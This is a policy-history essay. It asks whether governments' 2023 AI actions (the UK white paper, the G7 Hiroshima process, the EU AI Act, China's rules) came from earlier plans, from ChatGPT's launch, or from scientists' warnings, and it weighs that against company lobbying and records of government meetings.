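Much of the international work before ChatGPT built on the AI Principles that the OECD adopted in May 2019. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, summarises them as a call for AI that is inclusive, human-centred, fair, transparent, safe and accountable. Dozens of countries signed up, but the principles were not binding. Governments could develop them further in the OECD's expert groups or, from 2020, in the Global Partnership on AI.

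The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was attempting something stricter, an AI treaty. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) still referred to a "potential" legal framework there. By July 2022, the government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* referred to "ongoing Council of Europe negotiations". Diplomats had therefore begun work on the treaty before most of the public had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

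Before ChatGPT, the UN Secretary-General's digital agenda included a proposal for an advisory body on AI and plans for a Global Digital Compact, an agreement among member states on digital technology. The UN set up the advisory body in 2023, and that year's events may still have influenced its timing and instructions.

The EU was furthest ahead. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, issued an AI strategy and appointed an expert group in 2018, published a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It based the proposal on product safety law and set stricter rules for more sensitive uses, such as hiring or policing. A model with many uses fits badly into this scheme, and member governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, were already working on rules for general-purpose AI during 2022.

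General-purpose AI had already come up in Brussels before ChatGPT, which surely made the subject more urgent. Some later accounts miss this earlier history. Ritchie and colleagues begin with the European Parliament, which added references to general-purpose systems in June 2023. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues write in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) that regulators before ChatGPT mostly dealt with deepfakes and the control of information, and that its launch turned policymakers towards general-purpose AI.

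The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights shortly before ChatGPT's release. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) describes the Blueprint as voluntary guidelines on fairness, accountability and transparency for automated decisions that affect people's rights. NIST published its risk framework within two months of ChatGPT's release, so its staff must have done most of the work beforehand.

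The American government also took a harder approach to advanced AI in October 2022, when it stopped China from buying the most advanced computing chips. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that officials were "perhaps anticipating the release of ChatGPT", but they give no evidence for this, and the controls extended restrictions that the first Trump administration had placed on Chinese technology companies between 2018 and 2020. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress had warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era", and its members wanted export controls and a cautious approach to regulation at home. The chip controls show that American officials considered the most powerful AI systems strategically important before ChatGPT, though their concern was keeping a lead over China.

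China adopted binding AI rules earlier than most governments. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, it adopted rules for online recommendation systems in 2021 and for deepfakes, which Chinese regulators call deep synthesis, in 2022. It added rules for generative AI in July 2023. Since China had issued two sets of AI rules in two years, it might well have issued a third in 2023 without ChatGPT, but that set would probably have covered something else.

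No government published a full timetable for 2023. The last column of this table is an estimate based on what each had already started.

| Where | Position on 30 November 2022 | Probable course of 2023 on the old path |
|---|---|---|
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | Principles in place since 2019, with regular expert work | More guidance on applying the principles |
| EU | AI Act under negotiation, including general-purpose AI | Parliament's position, then talks between the institutions |
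| Council of Europe | Treaty negotiations under way | Further drafting |
| United Nations | Proposals for an advisory body and a digital compact | Consultations, perhaps the advisory body |
| United States | Blueprint published, NIST framework nearly finished | The framework in January, then voluntary adoption |
| China | Rules on recommendation systems and deepfakes | Enforcement, perhaps rules on another application |
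| United Kingdom | White paper on regulation overdue | The white paper and a consultation |

None of these efforts led to a meeting of national leaders about the dangers of advanced AI. Britain later hosted one, so its plans need a closer look.

### Britain's overdue white paper

The British strategy of September 2021 was a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". Most of it concerned skills, data, computing power and investment. The government also promised a white paper (a formal statement of policy) on regulation in early 2022.

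In July 2022 ministers published the shorter paper on a pro-innovation approach, invited comments, and postponed the white paper to late 2022. They proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators would apply a common set of principles in their own fields, using guidance and voluntary measures where they could. Ministers saw no need for new legislation at that stage, and they asked regulators to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

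The July paper already discussed the technology behind ChatGPT. One of its examples was a language model that produces text or images on request, and it listed the risks as leaks of private information, harmful content and the repetition of biases in the training data. Another was an imaginary start-up that wanted to use a large language model to give legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but was put off investing by uncertainty about the rules. Four months before ChatGPT's release, the British government saw language models mainly as a business opportunity with some familiar risks.

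The white paper also missed its new deadline. Boris Johnson had resigned as prime minister that summer, and his successor, Liz Truss, lasted 49 days. Rishi Sunak had been in office only a few weeks when ChatGPT appeared. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, dates the white paper to 29 March 2023, more than a year after the original target.

The pause letter became public the same day, so it cannot have influenced the white paper. ChatGPT could have, since ministers had four months to react to it. They acknowledged that models of this kind might require changes to their approach, but thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action". Otherwise they kept to their July 2022 plan of leaving existing regulators to oversee how companies used AI.

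The white paper therefore shows unusually directly what the government had planned before ChatGPT. The government had promised it in 2021 and finished it after ChatGPT but before any of the spring's warnings. Ministers had noticed the chatbot but had not abandoned their plan. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that ChatGPT alone was not enough to change British policy. White papers take months to get approved in Whitehall, and ministers may have begun to reconsider too late to change the text.

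### The promise on catastrophic risk

Near the end of the 2021 strategy, in a passage that fits badly with the rest, the government declared that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and a non-aligned one would pursue aims that people did not intend. Elsewhere the strategy said that concern about such systems was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", and it linked to a 2016 article in MIT Technology Review about the existential risk of AI. British ministers had thus officially accepted a milder version of what the extinction statement's signatories would say 20 months later.

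The government also set out tasks alongside the passage. The Office for AI, which was in charge of AI policy, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks. Officials would work with national security and defence staff and leading researchers on how "to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Within six months, the government was to have staff to watch for future developments and raise awareness of AI safety.

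Little seems to have come of this. In July 2022, ministers reported on their progress in an action plan under the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022). They listed dozens of activities, including new scholarships, a standards hub, a defence AI centre and research on AI in health care, but nothing on long-term safety or catastrophic risks. Some of the work on those risks may have been secret, since it involved the security services. But the plan also doesn't mention assessing the government's own technical expertise, which was hardly a sensitive task.

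In the regulation paper published the same day, ministers still said they would consider how to scan for "both immediate and long-term risks", a weaker commitment than the one they had made in 2021. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, later described long-term technology scanning as a weak point of British government.

Both sides of the dispute about the warnings can cite this passage. People who think Britain would have acted anyway can point out that the government had already taken up catastrophic risk in 2021, so officials in 2023 had a mandate and did not need scientists to introduce the subject. But ministers had let the subject drop for more than a year, and something in 2023 made them return to it. The passage therefore makes it less likely that the warnings gave the British government the idea of catastrophic risk,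 but they could still have been the reason the prime minister made it a priority.

### Was 2023 just the old schedule?

The strongest version of the "already planned" explanation, that governments in 2023 simply did what they had already planned to do, is nearly right for several of the year's events. NIST's framework, the British white paper and an independent review of Britain's computing capacity, which the government commissioned in 2022 and published in March 2023, would all have appeared without ChatGPT. The Council of Europe would have kept negotiating.

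The EU had also planned an AI Act before ChatGPT. The EU institutions reached political agreement on 8 December 2023, which Christodorescu and colleagues describe as the end of "years of preparation, development and negotiation". European elections were due in June 2024, so the negotiators had a reason to finish around then regardless of what AI companies did. The final rules for the most powerful models cannot be assumed to predate ChatGPT, since the draft was still changing in 2023.

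Even the Bletchley declaration contained a good deal of older material. Christodorescu and colleagues compared it with earlier international agreements and found that all but one of the issues it treats as critically important had already appeared in agreements such as the OECD principles. These included human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight and privacy. The exception was manipulated or deceptive content. Diplomats needed a text that 28 countries could accept, so they had good reason to start with wording that many of those countries had accepted before.

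They added the section on misuse and loss of control of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The old plans do not explain this section or three particular features of 2023.

**A summit of leaders on AI safety.** In April 2018 a House of Lords committee set a precedent of sorts by suggesting that Britain hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The proposal resembles the Bletchley Park summit mostly in location, though Ritchie and colleagues treat Bletchley as its late fulfilment. The committee wanted to discuss the ethical use of AI, and thought its real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligence. A parliamentary committee's suggestion did not commit the government to anything, and the date passed without a summit. At most, the committee introduced the idea that Britain was a suitable host.

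Earlier government plans left the testing of AI models before release to others. In 2021 the British government expected a private market in "AI assurance" to develop, with accountancy firms and specialised start-ups checking whether systems were safe and fair. In 2022 it wrote that companies should test their systems, but left regulators to decide what that required. NIST's framework was voluntary. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the AI Safety Institute that Britain created in November 2023 was the first government body of its kind.

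Before ChatGPT, individual politicians had raised catastrophic AI risk as a subject for international talks. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but Ritchie and colleagues found that no policy immediately followed. Britain's AI strategy treated catastrophic risk as a task for domestic officials. The international work Britain described in 2021 and 2022 was about shared values, technical standards, trade and preventing authoritarian governments from abusing AI.

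Christodorescu and colleagues write that the popularity of generative AI also shifted US policymakers' attention from harms caused by the use of AI to dangers that might emerge from the models' own capabilities. Much of Biden's executive order was about those dangers, whereas the Blueprint had been about harms from use. The AI Now Institute describes a similar break in Britain, a "pivot to 'AI safety'" in 2023 after three years of building AI policy into the machinery of government. The documents from 2021 and 2022 support both accounts, although both are retrospective and neat periods are easier to see in hindsight.

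The claim that everything was already planned therefore explains why governments acted at all in 2023 better than it explains the political level and subject matter of what they did. This does not show that the warnings caused the difference, because the plans did not anticipate ChatGPT, GPT-4 or the companies' lobbying either. Sunak took office shortly before ChatGPT was released, so any account of 2023 without ChatGPT should still include him as prime minister. He had extensive connections in Silicon Valley and was looking to technology for economic growth, so he might have hosted some kind of international technology event anyway, but it would more probably have been about investment than about losing control of AI.

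Britain may have had an unpublished plan for a safety summit, but the evidence against one is fairly good up to July 2022. That month's action plan includes spending as small as £0.5 million on research with the United States and £1 million for the Global Partnership on AI, so ministers would hardly have left out a gathering of world leaders. Britain then had three prime ministers in the four and a half months before ChatGPT's release, which would have made it hard to organise a summit in secret. A planning paper from the autumn of 2022 would overturn the conclusion that no summit was planned before ChatGPT, but one from April 2023 would not, because by then officials had seen both ChatGPT and the pause letter.

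## What did governments do in response to ChatGPT itself?

ChatGPT had been available for 119 days when the pause letter became public on 29 March 2023. Neither the letter nor the extinction statement can have caused anything governments decided before then. That period is the closest thing to a test of how governments reacted to ChatGPT alone, although it was short and governments had already scheduled some of what they did in it.

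### How many people used ChatGPT?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" and had more than a million registered users by 5 December. Nearly all of these researchers worked at OpenAI and had access to its usage data. According to *How popular is ChatGPT?*, a check on the growth claims by the research group AI Impacts, the only public source for the figure at the time seems to have been a tweet by Sam Altman.

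Journalists more often quoted a figure of 100 million monthly users for January 2023, from analysts at the investment bank UBS. According to *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), Inquirer Business' reprint of the Reuters report, about 13 million people a day visited the site that month, more than twice as many as in December. ITIF (2023), a technology think tank in Washington, gave UBS's figure for the end of December as 57 million.

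The UBS analysts did not have OpenAI's user records and worked from website visits, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Similarweb, whose traffic data they used, wrote in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* that the estimate was based only "in part" on its numbers. Wodecki (2023), in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*, reported 123 million users from a UBS note that same week. The claim of an outright record was also wrong, since AI Impacts found that the game Pokémon GO had spread faster. The UBS analysts had written only that they could not recall a faster start.

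In OpenAI's own data, ChatGPT passed 100 million weekly users only after a full year. Both figures could be right, because many people who try a website once in a month do not return every week, but the gap suggests that many of January's visitors were just curious. Chatterji and colleagues found that about 80% of active users in the first few months had typically masculine first names, so the early users were not representative of the public.

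The figures show that a very large number of people tried ChatGPT very quickly, but they are too imprecise to support much more than that. Politically, the exact number probably mattered less than the fact that people believed it. The South China Morning Post still repeated the figure of 100 million in its report on the G7 digital ministers' meeting at the end of April.

### Focusing events and policy windows

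Political scientists who study agenda-setting ask why governments take up one problem and neglect others that are just as serious. Thomas Birkland points to focusing events, which are sudden and fairly rare, and which the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. These events harm a particular place or group, or suggest that worse harm is coming. His main cases were natural disasters, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After such an event, groups that had long wanted policy changes find people more willing to listen.

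Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to ChatGPT's launch. The idea fits in most respects, but ChatGPT mostly impressed people instead of doing visible damage as an oil spill does. Somebody therefore had to explain what was dangerous about it, which gave scientists a larger role than they usually have after a disaster.

Rauchfleisch and colleagues also describe the launch as a carefully staged media event. The "research preview" label and AI Impacts' failure to find any news article that mentioned ChatGPT before its release both count against this description, and OpenAI may simply have been lucky to get so much attention.

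John Kingdon's model describes three streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as needing attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. When the three meet, a policy window opens briefly, and people Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs try to present their favourite proposals as solutions to the current problem.

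Khan, Smith and Meyer object that the model gives too little weight to the media, public opinion and social movements, and they add a "social stream" for them. This is relevant because the organisers of the pause letter were trying to influence public debate as well as officials. Other researchers think companies were better placed to use the window. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025) use Kingdon's model to study how the largest technology companies gained influence over policy, and treat ChatGPT's launch as the focusing event that sped this up.

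Birkland's theory implies that governments would react to ChatGPT quickly and address whatever harm it had made visible. Kingdon's implies that they would turn to proposals they already had, and that the response would vary with each country's politics. Together, the theories suggest roughly how governments would have responded to ChatGPT in 2023 without the warnings. They would have acted fast, reused old plans and talked about privacy, cheating, copyright and false information. If the warnings had a separate effect, the best place to look for it is where governments took up dangers that nobody could have noticed by using a chatbot.

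### What governments did before the letter

The table lists the most relevant official actions from the 17 weeks. It leaves out speeches and most local measures.

| Date | Action | Was ChatGPT the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2022 | EU member governments agree on their version of the AI Act, including general-purpose AI | No, they had been negotiating it for months |
| Early January 2023 | New York City's education department blocks ChatGPT on school networks | Yes |
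| 26 January | NIST publishes its risk framework | No |
| 26 January | Congressman Ted Lieu introduces a resolution, written by ChatGPT, urging Congress to pay attention to AI | Yes, though it had no legal effect |
| Early February | Italy's data protection authority orders the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' data | Perhaps indirectly |
| 13 March | Britain announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT | Probably |
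| Mid-March | The European Parliament's lead negotiators circulate draft duties for makers of general-purpose models | Probably in part |

ChatGPT clearly had some effect on governments independently of the pause letter. School officials and data protection authorities were dealing with chatbots, and British ministers had decided that the country needed its own expertise in the underlying models. At that point they wanted the taskforce to build British capability, and safety was a minor theme. The European Parliament's negotiators were adapting a law already in progress to cover a new kind of product. These responses are close to what one would expect from Birkland's and Kingdon's work.

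During these weeks, no government proposed a summit on AI safety, a public body to test models or a limit on training. This is only weak evidence that ChatGPT alone was not enough, because governments are slow. Even if ChatGPT on its own would have led to a summit by November, the chance of any public sign of it by late March might have been only one in five. The probability of finding no sign would then be 0.8 if ChatGPT was enough and nearly 1 if it was not, so finding none barely changes the odds.

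There was also some alarm about AI during this period. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) mentions Ezra Klein and Yuval Noah Harari among the people who drew attention to existential risk after the pause letter, but the articles it cites appeared in The New York Times on 12 and 24 March, before the letter was public. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 in mid-March. The 17 weeks therefore show how governments behaved when there had been some warnings about AI but neither of the two collective statements.

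### Italy's order and China's draft rules

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT just after the letter, but its reasons had little to do with the letter. In an order dated 30 March, it told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training its models on so much of it. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people, that OpenAI did not check users' ages, and that a fault on 20 March had exposed some users' data. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April, after it had given users more information and a way to object to the use of their data, and had added an age check.

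The order came one day after the pause letter, too soon for the letter to have prompted it, and the same authority had already acted against Replika in February. The authority's stated reasons are weaker evidence than the date, because a privacy regulator can act only on privacy grounds. Its officials would have written much the same order even if they had been worried about superintelligence.

On 11 April the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. Companies would have to ensure that their systems' output reflected "core socialist values" and did not undermine the state. They would also be responsible for the legality of their training data and have to submit a security assessment before offering a service to the public. The regulators also wrote that they wanted to encourage Chinese development of the technology. Baidu had presented its rival to ChatGPT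 in March, and Alibaba presented one on the day the draft came out.

China published its draft thirteen days after the letter. Chinese regulators may well have started writing it before the letter was public, and they could work from their rules on deepfakes, which had taken effect in January. Some of the letter's demands, such as labels for synthetic material and liability for harm, resemble what the regulators wanted, but they had required labels for deepfakes months earlier. Without the letter, China would almost certainly have published the same draft at about the same time.

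Other governments were thinking about competitiveness. In late April, Britain gave its new taskforce an initial £100 million, and ministers talked mainly about the economy and avoiding dependence on foreign technology. Scientists may have influenced the taskforce's later turn to safety, but that would not explain why the government created it.

### Who led the public debate?

If ChatGPT alone put AI on the agenda, public debate should have grown before the end of March. Two studies are relevant here, one of Swedish newspapers and one of Twitter.

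Bruinsma and colleagues searched a Swedish press archive for opinion articles that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318 and discarded those that mentioned AI only in passing, which left 74. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist then sorted these by whether the main argument concerned a concrete risk in the near future, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk at all.

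Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. People from companies and universities wrote the other four together. Near-term risks were the topic of 31 articles and long-term risks the topic of 11. Academics wrote eight of those 11, and politicians wrote none. The breakdown by risk includes only 12 articles by politicians, not 14, so the smaller counts may not be exact. None of the computer scientists made a case about long-term risk, while a single mathematician wrote four articles.

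The number of articles in Sweden rose sharply from January 2023, before the pause letter. At least one writer had also raised existential risk before the letter, in an article on 18 February that accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Most of the increase was in articles about near-term risks. Articles about long-term risks increased only modestly, even though the data cover nearly five months after the extinction statement, so the letter did not make existential risk the main subject of the debate.

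Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians were leading the debate. That is true of these opinion pages, but politicians can set an agenda in other ways, and editors may prefer to publish professors on a technical subject. Sweden is also an unusual case because Max Tegmark is Swedish and the Swedish media sometimes consult him as an expert. The sample of 74 articles in almost 24 years is too small to measure month-to-month changes.

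The Twitter study is much larger. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users posted between 30 November 2022 and 1 February 2023. They used one of OpenAI's later models to classify each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT and to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles. In a sample they checked by hand, 87% of the attitude ratings were correct.

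Just over half of the tweets were neutral and 31% were positive. Programmers and other technical workers tended to join the discussion early, and users whose jobs required more mathematics were more positive. People who wrote for a living joined later and were less enthusiastic. The discussion became more critical over the two months, mainly because sceptics joined. The early enthusiasts had not changed their minds. One wave of hostility followed a tweet on 10 December by a man who had published a children's book with the help of ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and art directors objected that this was unethical, lacked artistic integrity and devalued creative work.

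All of these tweets date from well before the pause letter. They show that ChatGPT did not need scientists' warnings to become controversial, and that creative work was an early source of conflict, as it later was in the G7's discussions. But Twitter users are not typical of the public, and the researchers collected only tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, so they could not tell whether people had become more worried about AI in general since November. They also could not tell whether any ministers read the tweets.

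Neither study contains a count of parliamentary speeches, but Bruinsma and colleagues summarise two larger studies of news coverage. In one, 47% of articles about AI between 2010 and 2021 explicitly addressed risks, though mentions of risk were falling towards the end of that period. In the other, English-language coverage of generative AI peaked around major technical advances and policy debates, and stories about regulation and security rose at the same times. The first study gives some reason to think that nothing was making risk more prominent in the news shortly before ChatGPT. The second groups technical advances with policy debates, so it does not separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from that of the letters.

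Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, has the same difficulty with British policy, because she treats the products and the fears about extinction as one crisis. She argues that a sense of crisis after the releases of late 2022 and early 2023, which included the idea of a threat to humanity, led the government to change its approach. Researchers could do better by counting how often members of a parliament mentioned AI each week, and how often they mentioned extreme risks from it. A rise in January would point to ChatGPT, but a rise in April would be harder to interpret because GPT-4 came out only 15 days before the letter.

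### How the G7 came to discuss generative AI

The G7 process is the easiest of the 2023 initiatives to trace in public documents. Japan took over the group's presidency in January 2023 and wanted to promote an arrangement for moving data safely between countries, which it had first raised internationally in 2019. The Japan Times (2023) called the arrangement one of Japan's main goals for the digital ministers' meeting in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April.

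AI was already on that meeting's programme. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) lists six subjects, and "responsible AI and global AI governance" is fifth, after data flows, infrastructure, the internet and emerging technologies. The ministers also attached a plan to make different countries' tools for trustworthy AI work together, which included a promise to cooperate on technical standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Action Plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI*. An annex like that takes months to negotiate, and it has more in common with the older work on AI principles than with the worries of April 2023.

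The Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, met Altman in Tokyo on 10 April, 12 days after the pause letter became public and 19 days before the ministers' meeting. Altman told reporters afterwards that he was considering opening an office in Japan. The Japanese government was interested in using ChatGPT in its departments if it could settle concerns about privacy and security. The meeting shows that Kishida, whose government would host the summit, was already paying attention to ChatGPT. Without a full record of the conversation, it is impossible to say whether Altman gave Kishida the idea of international talks or Kishida already had it.

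The ministers' discussions did not follow the order of the programme. Asia News Network (2023) reported that ChatGPT dominated the meeting. One participant said that every minister had talked about AI, and another called the discussions "very intense". Asia News Network explained the problem in terms of copyright, privacy and the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

After years of preparation, G7 ministers endorsed a new international partnership on data flows and hoped to launch it within months. They had much less ready on generative AI. They wrote that the technology was "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors", that they needed to "take stock in the near term" of its opportunities and challenges, and that they planned further talks. Generative AI looks like a late addition to an existing agenda, as one would expect if a new product had appeared after planning had begun.

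Three weeks later in Hiroshima, the leaders reused the ministers' sentence almost word for word. They kept the phrase about countries and sectors but changed "in the near term" to "immediately". They also suggested the same topics the ministers had in Takasaki, from governance and copyright to disinformation. The leaders added a name (the Hiroshima AI Process), a working group to run it, and a year-end deadline.

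The extinction statement appeared after the leaders had acted, and two other events came too late to cause the decision to hold G7 talks on generative AI or the choice of topics. Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google the day after the ministers published their declaration, and Altman testified to the Senate two weeks later. Either event could have helped to change "in the near term" to "immediately", but there are more ordinary explanations. Leaders' summits often approve what ministers agreed a few weeks before, and Kishida, whose constituency was in Hiroshima, had good reason to want an achievement named after the city.

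The pause letter is still a possible cause, and it may have helped make the ministers' discussions more intense. But the list of topics doesn't include the signatories' main concerns, the race to build more powerful systems and the loss of control over them. If the letter had been decisive, the list would probably at least mention more powerful future models.

Without the letter, the ministers would probably still have met in Takasaki on the same days, talked mostly about ChatGPT and agreed to continue their discussions. If the letter mattered, it was most likely by helping to convince political leaders that AI deserved their own attention. Kishida's meeting with Altman makes this only slightly less likely, because it also took place after the letter.

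### The code of conduct in October

In May, the G7 leaders committed to talks on generative AI but did not specify what the talks should produce. When the G7 digital ministers met online on 7 September, they described their subject as "advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems", which included generative AI. By the end of October, the talks had produced a code of conduct for companies on this broader subject.

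The code goes well beyond the Hiroshima list. Companies are to test their systems for dangers that include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. An ordinary user of ChatGPT in early 2023 would not have encountered any of these, so their inclusion is some evidence that the warnings influenced the code. The extinction statement came early enough to have influenced it.

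The more immediate source was probably the set of commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July, in which they promised to test for very similar dangers, including models that could "self-replicate". American officials took part in the G7 talks, and it would have been natural for them to bring a text that the largest developers had already accepted. If so, the scientists' influence on the code depends mostly on how those dangers got into the American commitments, since Japan and the other members had not put them on the list in May.

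## Who reached the decision-makers, the scientists or the AI companies?

In the spring of 2023, scientists and AI companies were both telling governments that advanced AI could become dangerous. The companies had paid lobbyists and easier access to ministers, while the scientists had more credibility because most of them were not selling anything. If officials began to address extreme risks because the companies raised them, the scientists' warnings deserve less credit than their organisers claim. But the two groups overlapped, and on 30 May members of both signed the same one-sentence warning.

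### A statement with two kinds of signatory

The Center for AI Safety's web page for the extinction statement lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio first, followed by the heads of three AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It labels Hassabis and Amodei "AI Scientists", as it does Hinton, but puts Altman under "Other Notable Figures". The labels are defensible, because Hassabis and Amodei were researchers before they ran companies, but they show how hard it is to divide the signatories into scientists and company leaders.

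The Center for AI Safety's press release listed the three chief executives first among the notable signatories, ahead of the textbook authors and the Turing Award winners. Some journalists also put the executives first. DW's headline was "Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'", although the article explained that Hinton and Bengio came first on the statement's list of signatories.

A minister who read the news that day may have trusted the academics because they knew the subject, or been struck that executives were warning people about their own industry. So even proof that the extinction statement caused a government to act would not show that scientists caused it to act.

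None of those three executives signed the pause letter, so any effect it had owed little to their endorsement. It was not free of commercial interests, though, since Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. When British ministers announced their summit in June, they mentioned the extinction statement but not the pause letter. The executives' support for the statement may have helped, but the statement was also two months newer and asked for less, and the pause letter had a problem with false signatures.

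Hinton's departure from Google is a better test of a scientist's influence, because he acted alone.

### What the companies asked for

In his Senate testimony on 16 May, Altman called for a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke a company's licence if it broke safety standards. He then spent about a month touring world capitals, where he met heads of government and told sold-out audiences that AI needed global regulation. OpenAI also proposed an international agency for the most advanced future systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

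OpenAI was less keen on rules for its existing products. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk". That label would have required transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September OpenAI followed up with a seven-page paper in which it argued that GPT-3, the model line behind ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself.

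OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 did not include the amendment. Parliament had also added an exemption that Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

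OpenAI told Perrigo that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It also said it had backed the new "foundation models" category, whose makers would have fewer duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so policymakers might well have dropped the amendment even without OpenAI's paper.

*Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes lobbying by the other companies. In March 2023, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate the risks of applications rather than the technology, which would have put most duties on the businesses using a model. That autumn, Google and Microsoft urged EU governments to delete a requirement to disclose copyrighted training data, and Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts. Meta sent governments a 134-page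 document with its own wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles.

The companies were therefore doing two kinds of lobbying. On his tour, Altman was asking for attention to future risks, much as the signatories of the extinction statement were. In Brussels, OpenAI and others were resisting binding duties on current products, whereas the signatories of the pause letter had asked for regulators, audits and liability. The resistance came first, since OpenAI was lobbying the Commission five months before it released ChatGPT and almost a year before Altman signed the extinction statement.

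These positions may be consistent, because a company can believe that GPT-3 is fairly harmless and that some later system will be dangerous. Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

Scientists and companies had both been urging governments to talk about future catastrophe, so when governments did, it is hard to tell which group mattered more. The subjects on which they disagreed are more informative. No government imposed a pause, and the European Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk. The companies wanted both outcomes, but governments also had their own reasons. French ministers hoped that the start-up Mistral would compete with the Americans, and British ministers had preferred voluntary measures since 2022.

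### What the meeting records leave out

Published British, American and European records give some information about who meets government leaders, but they cover different people and don't include what anyone said.

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out | When fuller papers normally open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ministers' quarterly returns | Minister, date, organisation or person, purpose in a few words | Officials' meetings; the content of the conversation | After about 20 years, with some released earlier on request |
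| White House visitor logs | Visitor's name, person visited, time | Visitor's employer; video calls; meetings elsewhere | Requests possible five years after a president leaves office, so from January 2030 for Biden; some papers up to seven years later |
| EU transparency register and related meeting lists | Lobbyists' interests and budgets; meetings of commissioners and senior staff; many meetings of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) | In 2023, meetings of lower-ranking Commission officials; most lobbying of national governments | After 30 years, with some Commission papers released earlier on request |

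Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is in charge of AI policy, publishes quarterly records of its ministers' meetings, gifts, hospitality and overseas travel. For most meetings on AI, the stated purpose is "To discuss AI". The records also contain mistakes. One entry for the last quarter of 2023 is dated 2013, and another, from June, has the note "come back to for list" instead of the participants' names.

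Special advisers, the political appointees who work closely with ministers, disclose even less. In the return that DSIT (2024) published for its advisers for early 2024, the only column for naming who an adviser had met was for senior media figures, so there was nowhere to record a lunch with an AI executive or a scientist worried about AI.

DSIT's (2023) list of meetings for April to June does not include OpenAI. But according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the science secretary, Chloe Smith, joined the prime minister's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. DSIT may have left the meeting for the prime minister's office to report because he hosted it. Anyone relying on DSIT's list alone would wrongly conclude that Smith had no contact with OpenAI that spring.

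Researchers do not always have to wait 20 years for the papers. In April 2025 someone requested documents about a series of meetings between DSIT's ministers and technology companies. Within two months, DSIT had released some of them, including a briefing for a meeting with Nick Clegg, who had been a senior executive at Meta (DSIT, 2025). A similar request about Hinton's meetings in May 2023 might show whether officials were already considering a summit.

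Some meetings may have left no records to release. Byline Times' *Sunak’s Private Meetings With Murdochs and Right-Wing Editors Were Purely ‘Social’* (2024) reported that the prime minister had met media owners and editors without civil servants present or minutes taken. There is no sign that he met AI executives this way, but the files might not show it if he had.

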